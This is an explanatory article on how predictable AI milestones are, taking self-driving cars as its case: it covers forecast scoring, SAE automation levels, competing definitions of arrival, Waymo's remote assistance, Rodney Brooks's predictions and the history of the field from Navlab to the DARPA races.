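# Self-driving cars and the predictability of AI milestones

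## Milestone forecasts and the self-driving car

A milestone forecast is a prediction that a stated achievement will happen by a stated date. In artificial intelligence (AI), the achievement might be a program beating the world chess champion or a car crossing a city without a driver. One common view is that a milestone is foreseeable when an established research programme is already approaching it, with working prototypes, agreed subproblems, shared measures of progress and several funded teams. For much of the 2010s, the self-driving car was the standard example of such a milestone.

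As of December 2026, driverless taxis carry paying passengers in many cities, but no car drives itself everywhere. Whether this vindicates the people who saw driving as a predictable milestone depends heavily on exactly what they predicted.

### What a forecast contains

A complete forecast has an event, a date and a probability. In April 2016, for example, the AI researcher Paul Christiano put a 60% probability on self-driving ride services being available in ten US cities by July 2023. He made about a dozen bets along these lines and lost them, as he described in *Self driving car bets* (2023). In his view, the first service that might have met the standard for even one city was in Phoenix, Arizona, in 2022.

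Levin's 2015 Fortune headline, *Google's self-driving cars are coming sooner than you think*, gives no date and no definite event, so nothing that happened afterwards could show it to be wrong. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) counts a statement about future AI as a prediction only if events could falsify it. One of its examples is a forecast of an AI "Omega point" in 2040, which requires the reader to work out first what would count as an Omega point and, more importantly, what would not. Forecasters deal with this by writing resolution criteria, the rules for deciding whether the event has happened. The roboticist Rodney Brooks published dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and reviewed them in *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01*. He worded them carefully because he expected people to insist that things he had placed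 in the future had already happened.

The forecast event can be a capability milestone or a deployment milestone. A capability milestone is met when a system can do a task to a stated standard, such as driving a fixed test route through city traffic without help. A deployment milestone, which matters more to passengers, is met when a system is in use at a stated scale, as with Christiano's ten cities. Deployment requires permits, vehicles and customers as well as a working car, and can come years after the capability. Muehlhauser (2015), in *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, preferred to forecast capabilities, which he thought were probably easier to forecast over long spans.

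A forecast includes a probability so that other people can score it. *When Will AI Be Created?*, a 2013 essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, passes on advice from the forecasting researchers Michael Horowitz and Philip Tetlock that forecasters who state numbers get feedback on their accuracy and can learn from it. Forecasts are usually checked for calibration and by Brier score. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, so if a well-calibrated forecaster says "60%" on a hundred occasions, the event happens about sixty times. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so a lower score is better.

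Christiano's 60% forecast scores (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36. A forecast of 30% would have scored 0.09, and one of 10% would have scored 0.01. If the ten-city milestone had been met on time, the same three forecasts would have scored 0.16, 0.49 and 0.81. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 in either case.

Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to be honest. If the true chance of the event is *p* and the forecaster states *q*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which simplifies to (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The second term doesn't depend on *q*, and the first is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so stating any other value makes the expected score worse.

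A single outcome is only weak evidence about who was right, though. The forecaster at 10% gave the actual result a 90% chance and Christiano gave it 40%, so the outcome favours the more sceptical forecast by 9 to 4. The dozen bets add little, because they were similar bets on the same few years of progress and were largely won or lost together. Christiano now thinks that 30 to 40% would have been right on the evidence he had in 2016, and that 10% would have been about as unreasonable as 60%.

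### How a self-driving car works

An automated car has to sense its surroundings, work out where it is, predict what other road users will do, plan a path and follow it. It repeats this cycle many times a second.

Google's test cars of 2011 carried two forward-facing cameras, four radars, a satellite positioning unit and a laser range finder that scanned in every direction, according to Scientific American's *Hands-Off Training*. The laser measures the distance to surrounding surfaces, radar is good at measuring speed, and a camera can tell a red light from a green one.

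Satellite positioning alone can be too coarse to place a car in its lane, so the software also compares what the sensors detect with a detailed stored map. Google's staff made the map by driving each route beforehand and marking the stop lights, school zones and other fixed features. Chris Urmson, the project's technical lead, described this as a way to "bootstrap some common sense into the car". But he said that it would probably have confused the car if a road crew had shifted the lanes half a width to the left since the mapping drive. John Leonard, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, admired the results but thought that driving on a prepared map was very different from sending a robot out with little prior information.

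Prediction is harder to prepare for. The software has to estimate whether the cyclist ahead will carry straight on, and whether the person at the kerb is about to step out. IEEE Spectrum's *Google's Autonomous Car Takes To The Streets* describes a demonstration in which a human took over twice because of everyday behaviour by other road users, once when a cyclist ran a red light and once when the car in front stopped and began to reverse into a parking space.

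The planner uses those predictions to choose a path and speed that follow the traffic rules and leave room for error. The control software turns the plan into steering, braking and acceleration, then measures the result and corrects it. Control was already impressive by 2010, when engineers from Stanford, Volkswagen and Oracle sent an automated Audi up the 20-kilometre Pikes Peak hill-climb course in Colorado at the limits of its handling. Engineers have since used neural networks, programs that learn from examples, for much of the sensing and prediction, and some newer designs combine several steps in one network.

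### The levels of automation

"Self-driving" is a loose word. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) avoids it, because people use it for a car with no driver present, for a car whose occupant is not driving, and for a car in which a machine does any part of the driving. SAE, an engineers' standards body, first issued its own scale in 2014. It grades systems by how they divide the work with the human:

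- Level 0: the human does all the driving, though the car may give warnings or brake in an emergency.
- Level 1: the system either steers or controls the speed, and the human does the rest.
- Level 2: the system steers and controls the speed while the human watches the road and supervises.
- Level 3: the system does all the driving within set limits, and the human must be ready to take over when it asks.
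- Level 4: the system does all the driving within set limits and, if something fails, reaches a safe state without human help.
- Level 5: the system does all of this wherever and whenever a typically skilled human could reasonably drive.

The "set limits" are called the operational design domain, meaning the places, roads, weather and hours in which the system is designed to work. A Level 4 taxi might cover one city in fair weather. It may also get advice from staff in a control centre and still count as Level 4. Even a Level 5 car is allowed to pull over and wait during a white-out snowstorm that would also stop a human driver.

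A system at a higher level can be easier to build than one at a lower level. Driverless airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have been at Level 4 for decades, but as SAE International points out, a Level 3 system for open roads, mixed traffic and bad weather is much harder to build. What a system can do depends on both its level and its domain, so a forecast that gives only the level omits most of what makes the task difficult. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* explains that levels apply to features rather than whole vehicles, so one car may have a feature for motorway traffic jams and another for parking, each with its own level and domain.

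### Why driving looked predictable

The general case for forecasting such milestones rests on Armstrong and colleagues' distinction between "grind" and "insight". Grind is progress on problems that people are confident effort and money will solve, and they can predict it quite well. Insight needs a new idea, and nobody knows when one will come. If a research programme has working prototypes and a list of known faults, the remaining work looks like grind.

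In 2004 the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane argued that a machine would struggle to turn left against oncoming traffic, because the turn involves too many factors for anyone to write down the rules. Six years later Google announced its automated cars. Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, use this sequence to show how fast the field had moved. The cars had driven 140,000 miles on ordinary streets and highways under human supervision, going up to 1,000 miles at a time without the supervisor feeling a need to step in. Templeton (2010), in *Google robocar breakthrough*, admitted that this had come sooner than he and many others had predicted. The prototype itself was therefore something of a surprise, and an argument from established programmes applies only once such a programme exists.

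Google hired veterans of the driverless-vehicle races that DARPA, the US military's research agency, held between 2004 and 2007. *Leave the Driving to It*, in American Scientist, reported that four mostly driverless electric minivans had travelled 15,000 kilometres from Italy to China. After 2010, distance driven without human help gave the field a rough common measure, and forecasts with dates followed. In 2011 Urmson called a decade "a safe estimate", but added that it was really hard to say. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said in 2012 that full self-driving technology would be ready by 2017. In *Transportation (Annotated)*, a Stanford-based panel (Stone, Brooks and colleagues, 2016) expected autonomous transport to be commonplace soon.

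Urmson later made it a personal goal to have self-driving cars ready by 2020, so that his two sons would never need a driving licence. Raj Rajkumar of Carnegie Mellon University, whose company had built a car that drove itself from San Francisco to New York, was less hopeful and expected fully autonomous cars to take another 10 to 20 years to go on sale. 99% Invisible's *Johnnycab (Automation Paradox, pt. 2)* covers both views. Leonard's doubts went back further. In 1995 an automated car had crossed the United States, driving itself for 98.2% of the way. He thought the other 1.8% required a kind of common-sense reasoning that no amount of mapping would supply, and if he was right, part of the remaining problem could be solved only with insight.

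| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| About 1970 | Early self-driving cars follow painted lines at low speed |
| 1980s | Carnegie Mellon University begins work on automated vehicles |
| 1995 | A car crosses the United States, 98.2% of the way without human intervention |
| 2004–2007 | DARPA holds its races for driverless vehicles |
| October 2010 | Google announces its project, with 140,000 supervised miles behind it |
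| 2012 | Brin says the technology will be ready by 2017 |
| 2022 | A driverless ride service in Phoenix becomes the first that might meet Christiano's standard |
| December 2026 | Driverless taxis carry paying passengers in many cities; no car drives itself everywhere |

People still disagree about what to learn from this history. IEEE Spectrum's *The Masterminds Behind Toyota’s Self-Driving Cars* describes a cycle of hype in which every ambitious deadline, including Brin's, was missed. Brooks, who had sat on the Stanford panel, made his 2018 predictions in response to that hype. Christiano remembers it differently. He says almost everyone he talked to thought even odds on ten cities were too generous, and the three people he consulted who worked on self-driving cars thought those odds were crazy. As he tells it, the optimism appeared in headlines, company valuations and Elon Musk's statements,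 while the engineers were doubtful. The taxis now on the road don't fully fit either account. They arrived after the famous deadlines, but they do much of what the doubters found hard to imagine. They bear out forecasts of Level 4 service in chosen cities, but Level 5 has not arrived.

A forecast about self-driving cars can go wrong in several separate ways. Its wording may leave unclear what counts as a self-driving car having arrived. The forecaster may assume the remaining work is all engineering when some of it requires discovery, or may extend a measured trend, such as the distance between human interventions, beyond the point where it holds. The forecaster may also underestimate the work of handling failures so rare that a test fleet hardly ever encounters them, which must be done before anyone can show that the car is safe, or the work of turning a car that drives well in one city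 into a service in many.

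## What counts as a self-driving car having arrived

Depending on the definition, self-driving cars arrived in 2018, 2020, 2022 or 2026, or have not arrived yet. The table applies six definitions to the United States as of December 2026.

| Definition | Date met |
|---|---|
| A driverless taxi service open to the public in one city | 8 October 2020, in Phoenix |
| Driverless taxi services in ten US cities | By late March 2026, if cities with a waiting list count |
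| Driverless taxi services in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | Not met (14 or 15 cities by September 2026) |
| A driverless taxi service that uses no remote assistance | Not met |
| A car that a private buyer can own, and sleep in while it drives | Not met |
| A Level 5 car | Not met |

Self-driving cars arrived more than six years ago by the easiest definition, but have not yet arrived by the hardest, which requires a Level 5 car.

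Even if driverless service in one city is enough to count, there is more than one possible date. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened its driverless service in the Phoenix area to the public on 8 October 2020 (Waymo 2020). Earlier that year, only 5 to 10% of its rides had been driverless, and the passengers on those rides had signed non-disclosure agreements. Christiano, judging by the terms of his bets, dated the first service that might count to 2022.

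The forecasting company Good Judgment had dated the arrival much earlier. Kapoor, MacDuffie and Wilde (2018), in *Good Judgment “Disruptions from Vehicle Innovations” Challenge*, describe a tournament in which forecasters estimated the probability that Waymo would launch a public driverless service before July 2018. Under the question's rules, a service for Waymo's selected "early riders" counted as public, and an employee could be in the car as long as nobody sat in the driver's seat. The organisers resolved the question as Yes on 13 March 2018. The crowd's forecast had drifted down from about 75% to 15%, which gave it a very poor final Brier score of (0.15 − 1)² = 0.72. If the rules had excluded early riders and on-board staff, the answer would have been No and the same 15% forecast would have scored 0.02.

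The date when Waymo reached ten cities is also imprecise. Waymo counted six US cities in a letter of 17 February 2026, and TechCrunch counted ten by late March, according to The Machine Herald (2026), an AI-written news site. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reported 15 in August. Two and a half weeks later, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reported 14, including three new ones.

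Waymo opens its services in stages, so such counts depend on which stage qualifies. In Dallas, it began serving people on an interest list in February 2026 and opened to everyone on 4 August (Waymo 2026). San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa opened to everyone on 14 October (Waymo 2026). A forecast that requires a service anyone can use would therefore put the ten-city milestone later than March. The count also depends on what "city" means. Waymo's San Francisco service extends to San Jose, itself one of the largest cities in the country, so counting municipalities gives a higher number than counting service areas.

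The private car is a different product. S&P Global Mobility, a market research firm, describes Level 5 as a family falling asleep in the car and waking up 200 miles away at Grandma's. It thinks buyers are unlikely to have a car that drives itself everywhere by 2035. Under SAE's definitions, though, the family needs only a Level 4 car whose operational design domain includes the whole route, and that car could arrive years before Level 5 does.

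### What the remote helpers do

The fourth definition fails because people in control centres help the vehicles. In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey wrote to seven American developers of automated vehicles, including Waymo, Tesla and Amazon's Zoox. According to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, all seven used remote staff to help their vehicles and refused to disclose how often.

Waymo described its system in a letter that the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) published with the other companies' replies. When a car meets an ambiguous situation, its software sends a request to a pool of agents. Within seconds, an agent sends back information or a suggestion, such as a path around an obstacle, which the software can accept or reject. The software keeps driving while it waits, and in the vast majority of cases it resolves the problem before the agent answers.

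Waymo's agents don't watch particular cars in case something goes wrong. Some of their work has little to do with driving, such as checking whether a car is clean or still occupied. A more experienced team in the United States deals with collisions, the police and tow trucks. This team also has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road, which is the closest Waymo comes to remote driving. The agent can prompt the car to move forward at 2 miles per hour with the steering at a fixed angle. Waymo said nobody had used the tool outside training.

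SAE's standard separates remote assistance, in which a person advises the system, from remote driving, in which a person operates the vehicle. Companies differ in what they let remote staff do. Tesla told Markey's office that its remote staff can take control of a car and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents are on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, which together drive more than four million miles a week. Seventy people cannot be driving 3,000 cars, but they could be helping them quite often. Seventy agents on duty around the clock supply about 42 million seconds of attention a week, or roughly ten seconds per mile driven. If each car asked for help every three miles, the agents would have about half a minute for each request. Brooks writes that people believe the requests come every few miles. The staffing figures are consistent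 with both that rate and a much lower one. Waymo says that requests per mile have fallen over time but has not published the rate.

Two incidents show how much this help matters. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask an agent to confirm first, and that day they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. The Spokesman-Review reported a "concentrated spike" in requests and said that stopped cars blocked intersections. In the second incident, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. Waymo says its software can reject bad advice, but it did not do so in this case. The agents therefore influence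 how the cars drive even though they never operate the controls, and a taxi service that could do without them would be a real advance on the present one.

People also disagree about whether the helpers were a secret. Markey's office says that the public was largely unaware of them. Waymo said at a Senate hearing that some of the helpers work in the Philippines, and the newsletter writer Andrew Miller (2026) objected to the "gotcha" satisfaction with which people greeted that statement. Waymo had described the helpers publicly before the hearing. Its *Fleet response* (2024) compared them to a friend whom the car can phone.

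### Brooks's 2032 prediction

Remote assistance is also central to a dispute about one of the best-known forecasts in the field. On 1 January 2018 Rodney Brooks predicted that before 2032 no major US city would have a driverless taxi service offering "arbitrary pick and drop off locations, even in a restricted geographical area". Beside the date he noted that Uber, Lyft and conventional taxis could already offer this. *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01* (Brooks, 2020) repeats the prediction in the same wording, which does not mention remote helpers.

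Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, keeps his comments from earlier years next to the prediction, which shows how his position changed. In January 2024 he wrote that such a service had looked close "until the dirty laundry came out". He meant Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, which had admitted that its staff intervened a few percent of the time. General Motors had suspended the service in late 2023, after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another car had hit. Also in January 2024, the Los Angeles Times column *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) suggested that the removal of robotaxis from the streets had vindicated the sceptics.

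But Waymo kept operating, and in January 2025 Brooks conceded that it now had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years earlier than he had predicted. He added a new category to his scorecard, "hemming and hawing", instead of marking the prediction wrong. The category is for achievements that look like what he predicted but depend on human help that the companies don't disclose.

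Brooks set out the argument more fully in mid-2026 in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026). He argues that companies promised cars that would drive themselves, and that Waymo only appears to have delivered them. He counts three groups of people behind the service: customer agents whom passengers can call, remote staff who tell a car to ignore a dead traffic light or turn the other way, and gig workers who go out to close doors left open.

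In November 2025 Brooks also saw a Waymo get stuck outside his house. It tried three times to squeeze past a delivery truck with a long, heavy load sticking out of the back, and Brooks kept the car away by walking straight at it. It eventually turned round and left, and he infers that a remote agent had told it where to go.

There is a case that Brooks has changed his criteria since 2018. Back then he specified the kind of city, the pick-up points and the size of the area, but he didn't mention remote help. He used Uber as his standard of comparison, and for the passenger a Waymo ride is much like an Uber ride without the driver. He now argues that a Level 4 car is supposed to work without remote help, but SAE's standard allows it.

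His handling of another prediction makes this harder to defend. In 2018 he also said that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. He has since agreed to count remotely assisted taxis towards the fifty, on the grounds that the world has changed. That doesn't put the prediction at risk, because Waymo operates in far fewer than fifty cities. He has not agreed to count them for the 2032 prediction, where doing so would probably mean that he had lost.

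The case for Brooks is that his predictions should be judged by what the words meant when he made them. In 2018, he says, a self-driving car meant one that went wherever it was told with no further human control inputs. Much of the commercial appeal was in not paying a driver, and paying staff to help the cars brings back part of that cost. Brooks was responding to what companies were promising at the time. If an industry delivers less than it promised but keeps the name, it seems unfair to judge the forecaster by the lesser product.

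After two dozen rides in 2025, Brooks complained that Waymo chooses where to pick him up and rarely drops him right at his house. He treats this mostly as an inconvenience, but it also gives him another argument. The prediction specified "arbitrary" locations from the start, and if he is right, Waymo's arguably don't qualify.

On remote help, the charge of moving the goalposts is stronger than the defence. A forecaster who means to exclude something has to say so, especially when the forecast will stand for fourteen years. The objection about pick-up points is a better defence, but it depends on how far a passenger may have to walk before a location stops being arbitrary, and the prediction doesn't include a distance. No neutral judge ever assessed the prediction, but one would probably have marked it wrong by the end of 2024.

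### The Metaculus questions

Metaculus, a forecasting website where anyone can enter probabilities, writes down resolution criteria in advance, but its questions on self-driving cars still give dates that are hard to compare. An early question, *Fully autonomous self-driving cars by 2018?* (zavaindar, 2015), drew a forecast of 35% and resolved as No on 9 January 2018. Nine weeks later, Good Judgment declared that Waymo had launched a driverless service open to the public. The two results are compatible because "fully autonomous self-driving cars" and "a driverless service" were different events under different rules, though a reader could hardly tell that from the titles alone.

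In March 2020 the site began to use SAE's levels. Metaculus' *When will these degrees of self-driving car autonomy be developed* (2020) asks when each level will be "commercially available". A copy stored in September 2025 shows these dates:

| Level | Date shown | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Level 3 | 15 April 2021 | Resolved |
| Level 4 | 20 October 2020 | Resolved |
| Level 5 | 4 August 2029 | Open; the date is a forecast |

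In January 2025, the median Metaculus forecast for Level 5 self-driving cars was November 2029, and the middle 50% of the probability ran from September 2026 to May 2036.

Level 4 is dated six months before Level 3. That order may be correct, though it looks like a mistake, because a lower level can be harder to build than a higher one. The Level 4 date is twelve days after Waymo opened its service in Phoenix, so that launch probably determined it. If so, offering rides in one place was enough to make Level 4 "commercially available", and the cars didn't have to be for sale.

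The Level 5 part cannot resolve in the same way, because no single event would show that a car can drive everywhere. A launch in Phoenix, or even in every large city in the country, would not be enough. Accepting a manufacturer's announcement would be easy, but the question would then measure what companies are willing to say about their cars.

Availability is just as hard to define. isinlor and casens (2020) posed a similar question on the same site, *When will self-driving taxis be available to Metaculus users?* In November 2025, forecasters there expected the first such service in October 2026. So a self-driving vehicle had counted as available on Metaculus since 2020, while forecasters still expected self-driving taxis to be almost a year away.

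A well-known bet has a related weakness, in that two of its terms can favour opposite sides. The programmers John Carmack and Jeff Atwood have bet $10,000 for charity on whether Level 5 cars will be available to passengers "in major cities" by 1 January 2030. Carmack says they will and Atwood says they won't. *The 2030 Self-Driving Car Bet*, which Atwood wrote under his pen name, codinghorror, adds that the car must perform all driving tasks under all conditions, apart from natural disasters and emergencies. That should settle the bet for Atwood if, by 2029, driverless taxis cover every major city but cannot manage the mountain roads between them. Without that definition, "in major cities" would favour Carmack in this case, while "Level 5" would favour Atwood.

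### Writing a milestone that can be scored

A scorable milestone should be observable by an outsider, such as whether a car comes when someone in Dallas orders one through an app. A forecast that Waymo's cars will request help less than once per hundred miles would be precise, but it can't be scored at present because nobody outside the company can see how often they do.

The definition of a self-driving car's arrival should not depend on labels. People can disagree about what "self-driving", "driverless" and "Level 4" mean, and companies choose names for their own reasons. Tesla sells a feature called Full Self-Driving that, according to Senator Ed Markey's office, still needs constant human supervision. A safer definition is that nobody is in the front seats and the passenger is free to sleep.

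The scale needs to be stated in countable units. Good Judgment Open's *In how many US metropolitan areas will Waymo One* (2025) does this fairly well by using the number of metropolitan areas where the service operates on 31 December 2027, with Waymo's published data as a source. It would be better if it also specified whether a city with a waiting list counts.

A prediction should also state what human help is allowed. Brooks's revised rule for his fifty-city prediction is a good model because it allows a remote operator to intervene but excludes any service with a safety driver in either front seat. There would be little to dispute about his 2032 prediction if he had specified this in 2018.

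Finally, the forecast needs a named judge other than the forecaster, chosen at the start. Brooks has publicly reviewed his own predictions every year, which is more than most forecasters do, but he still decides what his words meant.

Under these rules, the 2032 prediction might have read as follows. Before 1 January 2032, in at least one of the twenty most populous US cities, any adult will be able to hail a taxi by app at any hour, with no staff in the car or following it. The taxi will stop within 50 metres of any legal stopping place the passenger chooses, throughout an area of at least 50 square kilometres. Remote staff may send advice but may not steer, brake or accelerate. A named transport reporter will take twenty test rides and then decide whether the service meets these conditions.

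A forecaster who shares Brooks's view of remote help could make a second prediction on the same terms, but with no remote advice allowed. Test rides alone would not settle it, because a passenger can't always tell when a car is getting remote help. The judge would also need the company's logs, and the forecaster would have to arrange access to them before the bet began.

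## Whether the remaining work is engineering or discovery

After settling what counts as a self-driving car, a forecaster still has to judge whether the remaining work is grind, which needs only effort and money, or insight, which needs a new idea. To support the view that the timing of grind can be predicted, Armstrong and colleagues point out that project managers are often good at estimating how long a project will take, at least when they aren't working on it themselves. When many engineers work on many parts of a problem, their delays and successes also tend to average out. The extreme case is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip, which held for decades although nobody could have said where the next improvement would come from.

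An insight is a single event, so errors in forecasting it can't average out as they can over many small steps. It is also hard to estimate how far away a missing idea is, because anyone who could describe it exactly would nearly have it. Armstrong and colleagues illustrated this with the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers dating from 1859, and asked how anyone would predict when mathematicians would solve it. In November 2026 a mathematician working with an AI system proved it, so forecasts can now be compared with the date of the proof.

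Grind and insight differ in degree. A forecast that assumes grind is no more accurate than any other unless the forecaster makes a good case that the goal needs no insight. In 2014, Armstrong and colleagues thought few AI predictions had made this case convincingly. One exception was the prediction that people could build an AI by scanning a human brain and simulating it.

### When to trust the experts

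The quality of expert judgement depends mainly on the task, so the engineers who build self-driving cars may not be the best people to ask whether the remaining work is routine engineering. The psychologist James Shanteau listed the features of tasks that experts do well and of tasks that they do badly. The table applies his list to forecasting when self-driving cars will arrive, which is a different task from building them.

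| Experts judge well | Experts judge badly | Forecasting self-driving cars |
|---|---|---|
| Static stimuli | Changing stimuli | Bad: technology, laws and companies all change while the forecast stands |
| Decisions about things | Decisions about behaviour | Mixed: the car is a thing, but it drives among people |
| Experts agree on the stimuli | Experts disagree on them | Bad: they disagree about what a good test drive shows |
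| More predictable problems | Less predictable problems | Mixed: known faults are predictable, rare situations are not |
| Some errors expected | Few errors expected | Good: everyone expects dates to be off by some years |
| Repetitive tasks | Unique tasks | Bad for the first service, better for later cities |
| Feedback available | Feedback unavailable | Mixed: quick for engineering, slow for dates |
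| Objective analysis available | Subjective analysis only | Mixed: distances are measurable, the remaining work is not |
| Problem decomposable | Problem not decomposable | Good: sensing, prediction, planning and control are separate parts |
| Decision aids common | Decision aids rare | Bad: no standard model turns test results into a date |

Armstrong and colleagues place AI prediction in general firmly among the tasks on which experts tend to perform poorly. Progress in self-driving is easier to predict, mainly because engineers can divide driving into parts and measure some of them.

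Feedback is especially important, and it is easy to misjudge with self-driving cars. An engineer who changes how a car turns left may see the result the next day, and after a few hundred changes will have a good sense of what works. But an engineer who predicted in 2012 that the cars would be ready in 2017 had to wait five years for one piece of feedback. Skill at improving the cars doesn't carry over to predicting when they will be ready. Armstrong and colleagues suggest having experts design a simple model and using its output as the forecast, which often works better than asking them for the forecast directly.

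### The 1995 drives

The argument that the remaining work on self-driving cars is engineering depends on the field having an established research programme. In 1995 the field met only some of the conditions for one.

In July of that year Navlab 5, a converted Pontiac minivan from Carnegie Mellon University, travelled from Pittsburgh to San Diego. It steered itself for 2,800 of the 2,850 miles, the source of the famous 98.2% figure (Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute, 2015). The institute's *No Hands Across America!* explains that the program used video images to find the road ahead and choose a steering direction, while the two researchers on board worked the throttle and brake. Because the system only steered, it would be Level 1 on SAE's later scale.

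That autumn a Mercedes from the University of the Bundeswehr in Munich made a 1,758-kilometre trip between Munich and Odense, Denmark. The engineer Ernst Dickmanns and his team had fitted it with black-and-white cameras and a computer that controlled steering and speed. Dyna-Vision's *Long distance drive VaMP 1995* describes the trip as partly a response to the American one and gives a top speed of 180 kilometres per hour on a free stretch of autobahn.

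The Mercedes drove itself for 95% of the distance. It averaged about 9 kilometres between system resets, and its longest automatic stretch was 158 kilometres. More than half of the resets needed no human help, so those that did were at least 18 kilometres apart on average. The safety driver had to take over at roadworks with yellow lane markings, for example, because the software had no model of them.

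The American car had the higher percentage, 98.2% against 95%, but the German car was doing more of the driving, so comparing the percentages is misleading about which was closer to driving itself. Both cars spent most of their time on motorways, where there are no pedestrians and all the nearby traffic goes the same way.

The field was well funded. PROMETHEUS, the European programme that Dickmanns's car belonged to, received €749 million between 1987 and 1995, and in 1991 the United States set aside $650 million for research on automated highways. Even so, a member of the American team later recalled in Robotics Trends that the field at the time was "about discovery and expanding technical frontiers".

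Dean Pomerleau, one of the researchers who rode in Navlab 5, remembers the team saying that fully autonomous driving was 10 to 20 years away. Waymo opened its driverless service in Phoenix 25 years later. The forecast was fairly good given that Navlab 5 could not brake on its own, but Pomerleau was recalling it two decades afterwards, and people tend to remember their predictions as more accurate than they were.

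### The DARPA races

The DARPA races gave every team the same course on the same day, so for the first time outsiders could compare the cars directly.

| Race | Course | Result |
|---|---|---|
| March 2004 | 150 miles of desert | Nobody finished; the best car went 7.3 miles |
| October 2005 | 132 miles of desert | 5 of 23 finished, one of them outside the time limit |
| November 2007 | 60 miles in a mock city | 6 of 11 finished |

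Carnegie Mellon's car went furthest in 2004, before it got stuck on an embankment. Nineteen months later, 22 of the 23 finalists beat its distance. Stanford's car won in 6 hours 54 minutes, averaging about 19 miles per hour. The best distance had grown eighteenfold, and might have grown more on a longer course.

Progress that fast, by many teams at once, is what one would expect from routine engineering. But the races also produced at least one idea, that detailed maps are valuable. Chris Urmson, who raced for Carnegie Mellon before he joined Google, counted this among the races' main insights, according to The Atlantic Cities' *The First Look at How Google’s Self-Driving Car Handles City Streets*.

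By 2016 several companies were testing on public streets, and driving met all four conditions for an established programme.

| Condition | 1995 | 2007 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working prototypes | On motorways | On a closed mock-city course | On city streets, with a safety driver |
| Agreed subproblems | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Shared measures of progress | No | In races only | Roughly, by distance between interventions |
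| Several funded teams | Yes | Yes | Yes, including large companies |
| Years until Waymo's public driverless service | 25 | 13 | 4 |

The conditions were useful as a rough guide to how close the first service was, but less useful for setting a date. In 2016 a forecaster who relied on them could reasonably have expected service in one city within a few years, and would have been right, but Christiano's ten cities by 2023 looked reasonable on the same evidence. The conditions also leave out something important, because a field can have money, prototypes and agreed measures and still lack methods good enough to finish the job.

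### The left turn

Levy and Murnane's argument about the left turn implied that automated driving still needed more than one new idea. About ten years later, a reporter for The Atlantic Cities sat in the back of a Google car as it turned left across five lanes of oncoming traffic.

The argument's two premises are that nobody can write down everything a driver takes into account in the turn, and that a computer can do only what somebody has written down for it. If both were true, the conclusion would follow.

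The first premise is true of human drivers, but a car doesn't have to turn left the way a human does. People judge by eye whether there is time to cross, and most could not say how they do it. A car with radar and a laser can measure the gap. Suppose the turn takes 5 seconds and the nearest oncoming car is 90 metres away, travelling at 15 metres per second. It will arrive in 6 seconds, which leaves a margin of one second, so a program that requires a larger margin will wait. That rule takes a line or two of code. But it assumes the other driver keeps to the same speed, and much of the difficulty is then in predicting what people will do.

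Engineers also didn't have to think of all the rules in advance. At first, Google's car made every left turn along a fixed path and varied only its speed. The team then noticed that cars arriving at a green light follow a very different path from cars starting from a standstill, and changed the software to compute a new path as needed.

The second premise failed because of machine learning. Instead of stating a rule, engineers can collect many recorded examples of what road users did in each situation. The training program compares the software's prediction with the recording, adjusts the software slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this a very large number of times. The trained software may predict what oncoming drivers will do well even if no engineer can say what rule it follows.

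Levy and Murnane were still right that some of what drivers know is hard to put into words. At the time of the reporter's ride, the Google car couldn't recognize when another driver was waving it into a lane or using eye contact to ask to merge, and it couldn't interpret honking. But they were wrong to assume that a machine couldn't do what people couldn't write down.

### New methods partway through

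The same ride included a good example of grind. The car slowed for a row of orange cones and announced that the lane was blocked, but didn't move into the empty lane next to it. The test driver took over. Dmitri Dolgov, who led the software work, logged the incident on a laptop. He said developers would import the recording and turn it into a test scenario in which the right answer was to change lanes, and later versions would have to handle it. Google could also test changes over hundreds of thousands of simulated miles before a car left the garage.

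If this was all the work that remained, a forecaster could have worked out a completion date from the number of open faults and how fast the team was closing them. But the team's tools were changing too. Urmson credited better object classification, better machine vision and machine learning for the move from motorways to city streets. He said that early in the project, the software was lucky to tell a car from a pedestrian.

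A larger change came from outside the field in 2012, when a neural network with many layers won the leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin. The approach, known as deep learning, soon spread to automated cars, first for recognising objects and later for predicting how they would move. Companies such as Wayve and Tesla have since trained networks end to end to turn sensor data into a driving path or command, with little or no hand-written planning.

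Forecasts made in 2010 from Google's prototype relied on methods that engineers later replaced. Nobody knows whether the older methods would eventually have led to driverless taxis, but it seems doubtful that they would have done so by 2020, and to that extent the remaining work required discovery as well as engineering.

Even if the remaining work requires discovery, it may be reasonable for a field with several well-funded teams to expect some helpful discovery within a decade without knowing what it will be. Pomerleau trained a small neural network to steer from camera images in the late 1980s. For more than twenty years, learned driving was short of data and computing power, but computing power was growing on a fairly regular schedule. Useful discoveries can also come from outside the field, as the people who made deep learning work on images were not trying to build cars. These reasons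 support a forecast with a wide range of dates, but not one as narrow as "ready by 2017".

### Moravec's paradox

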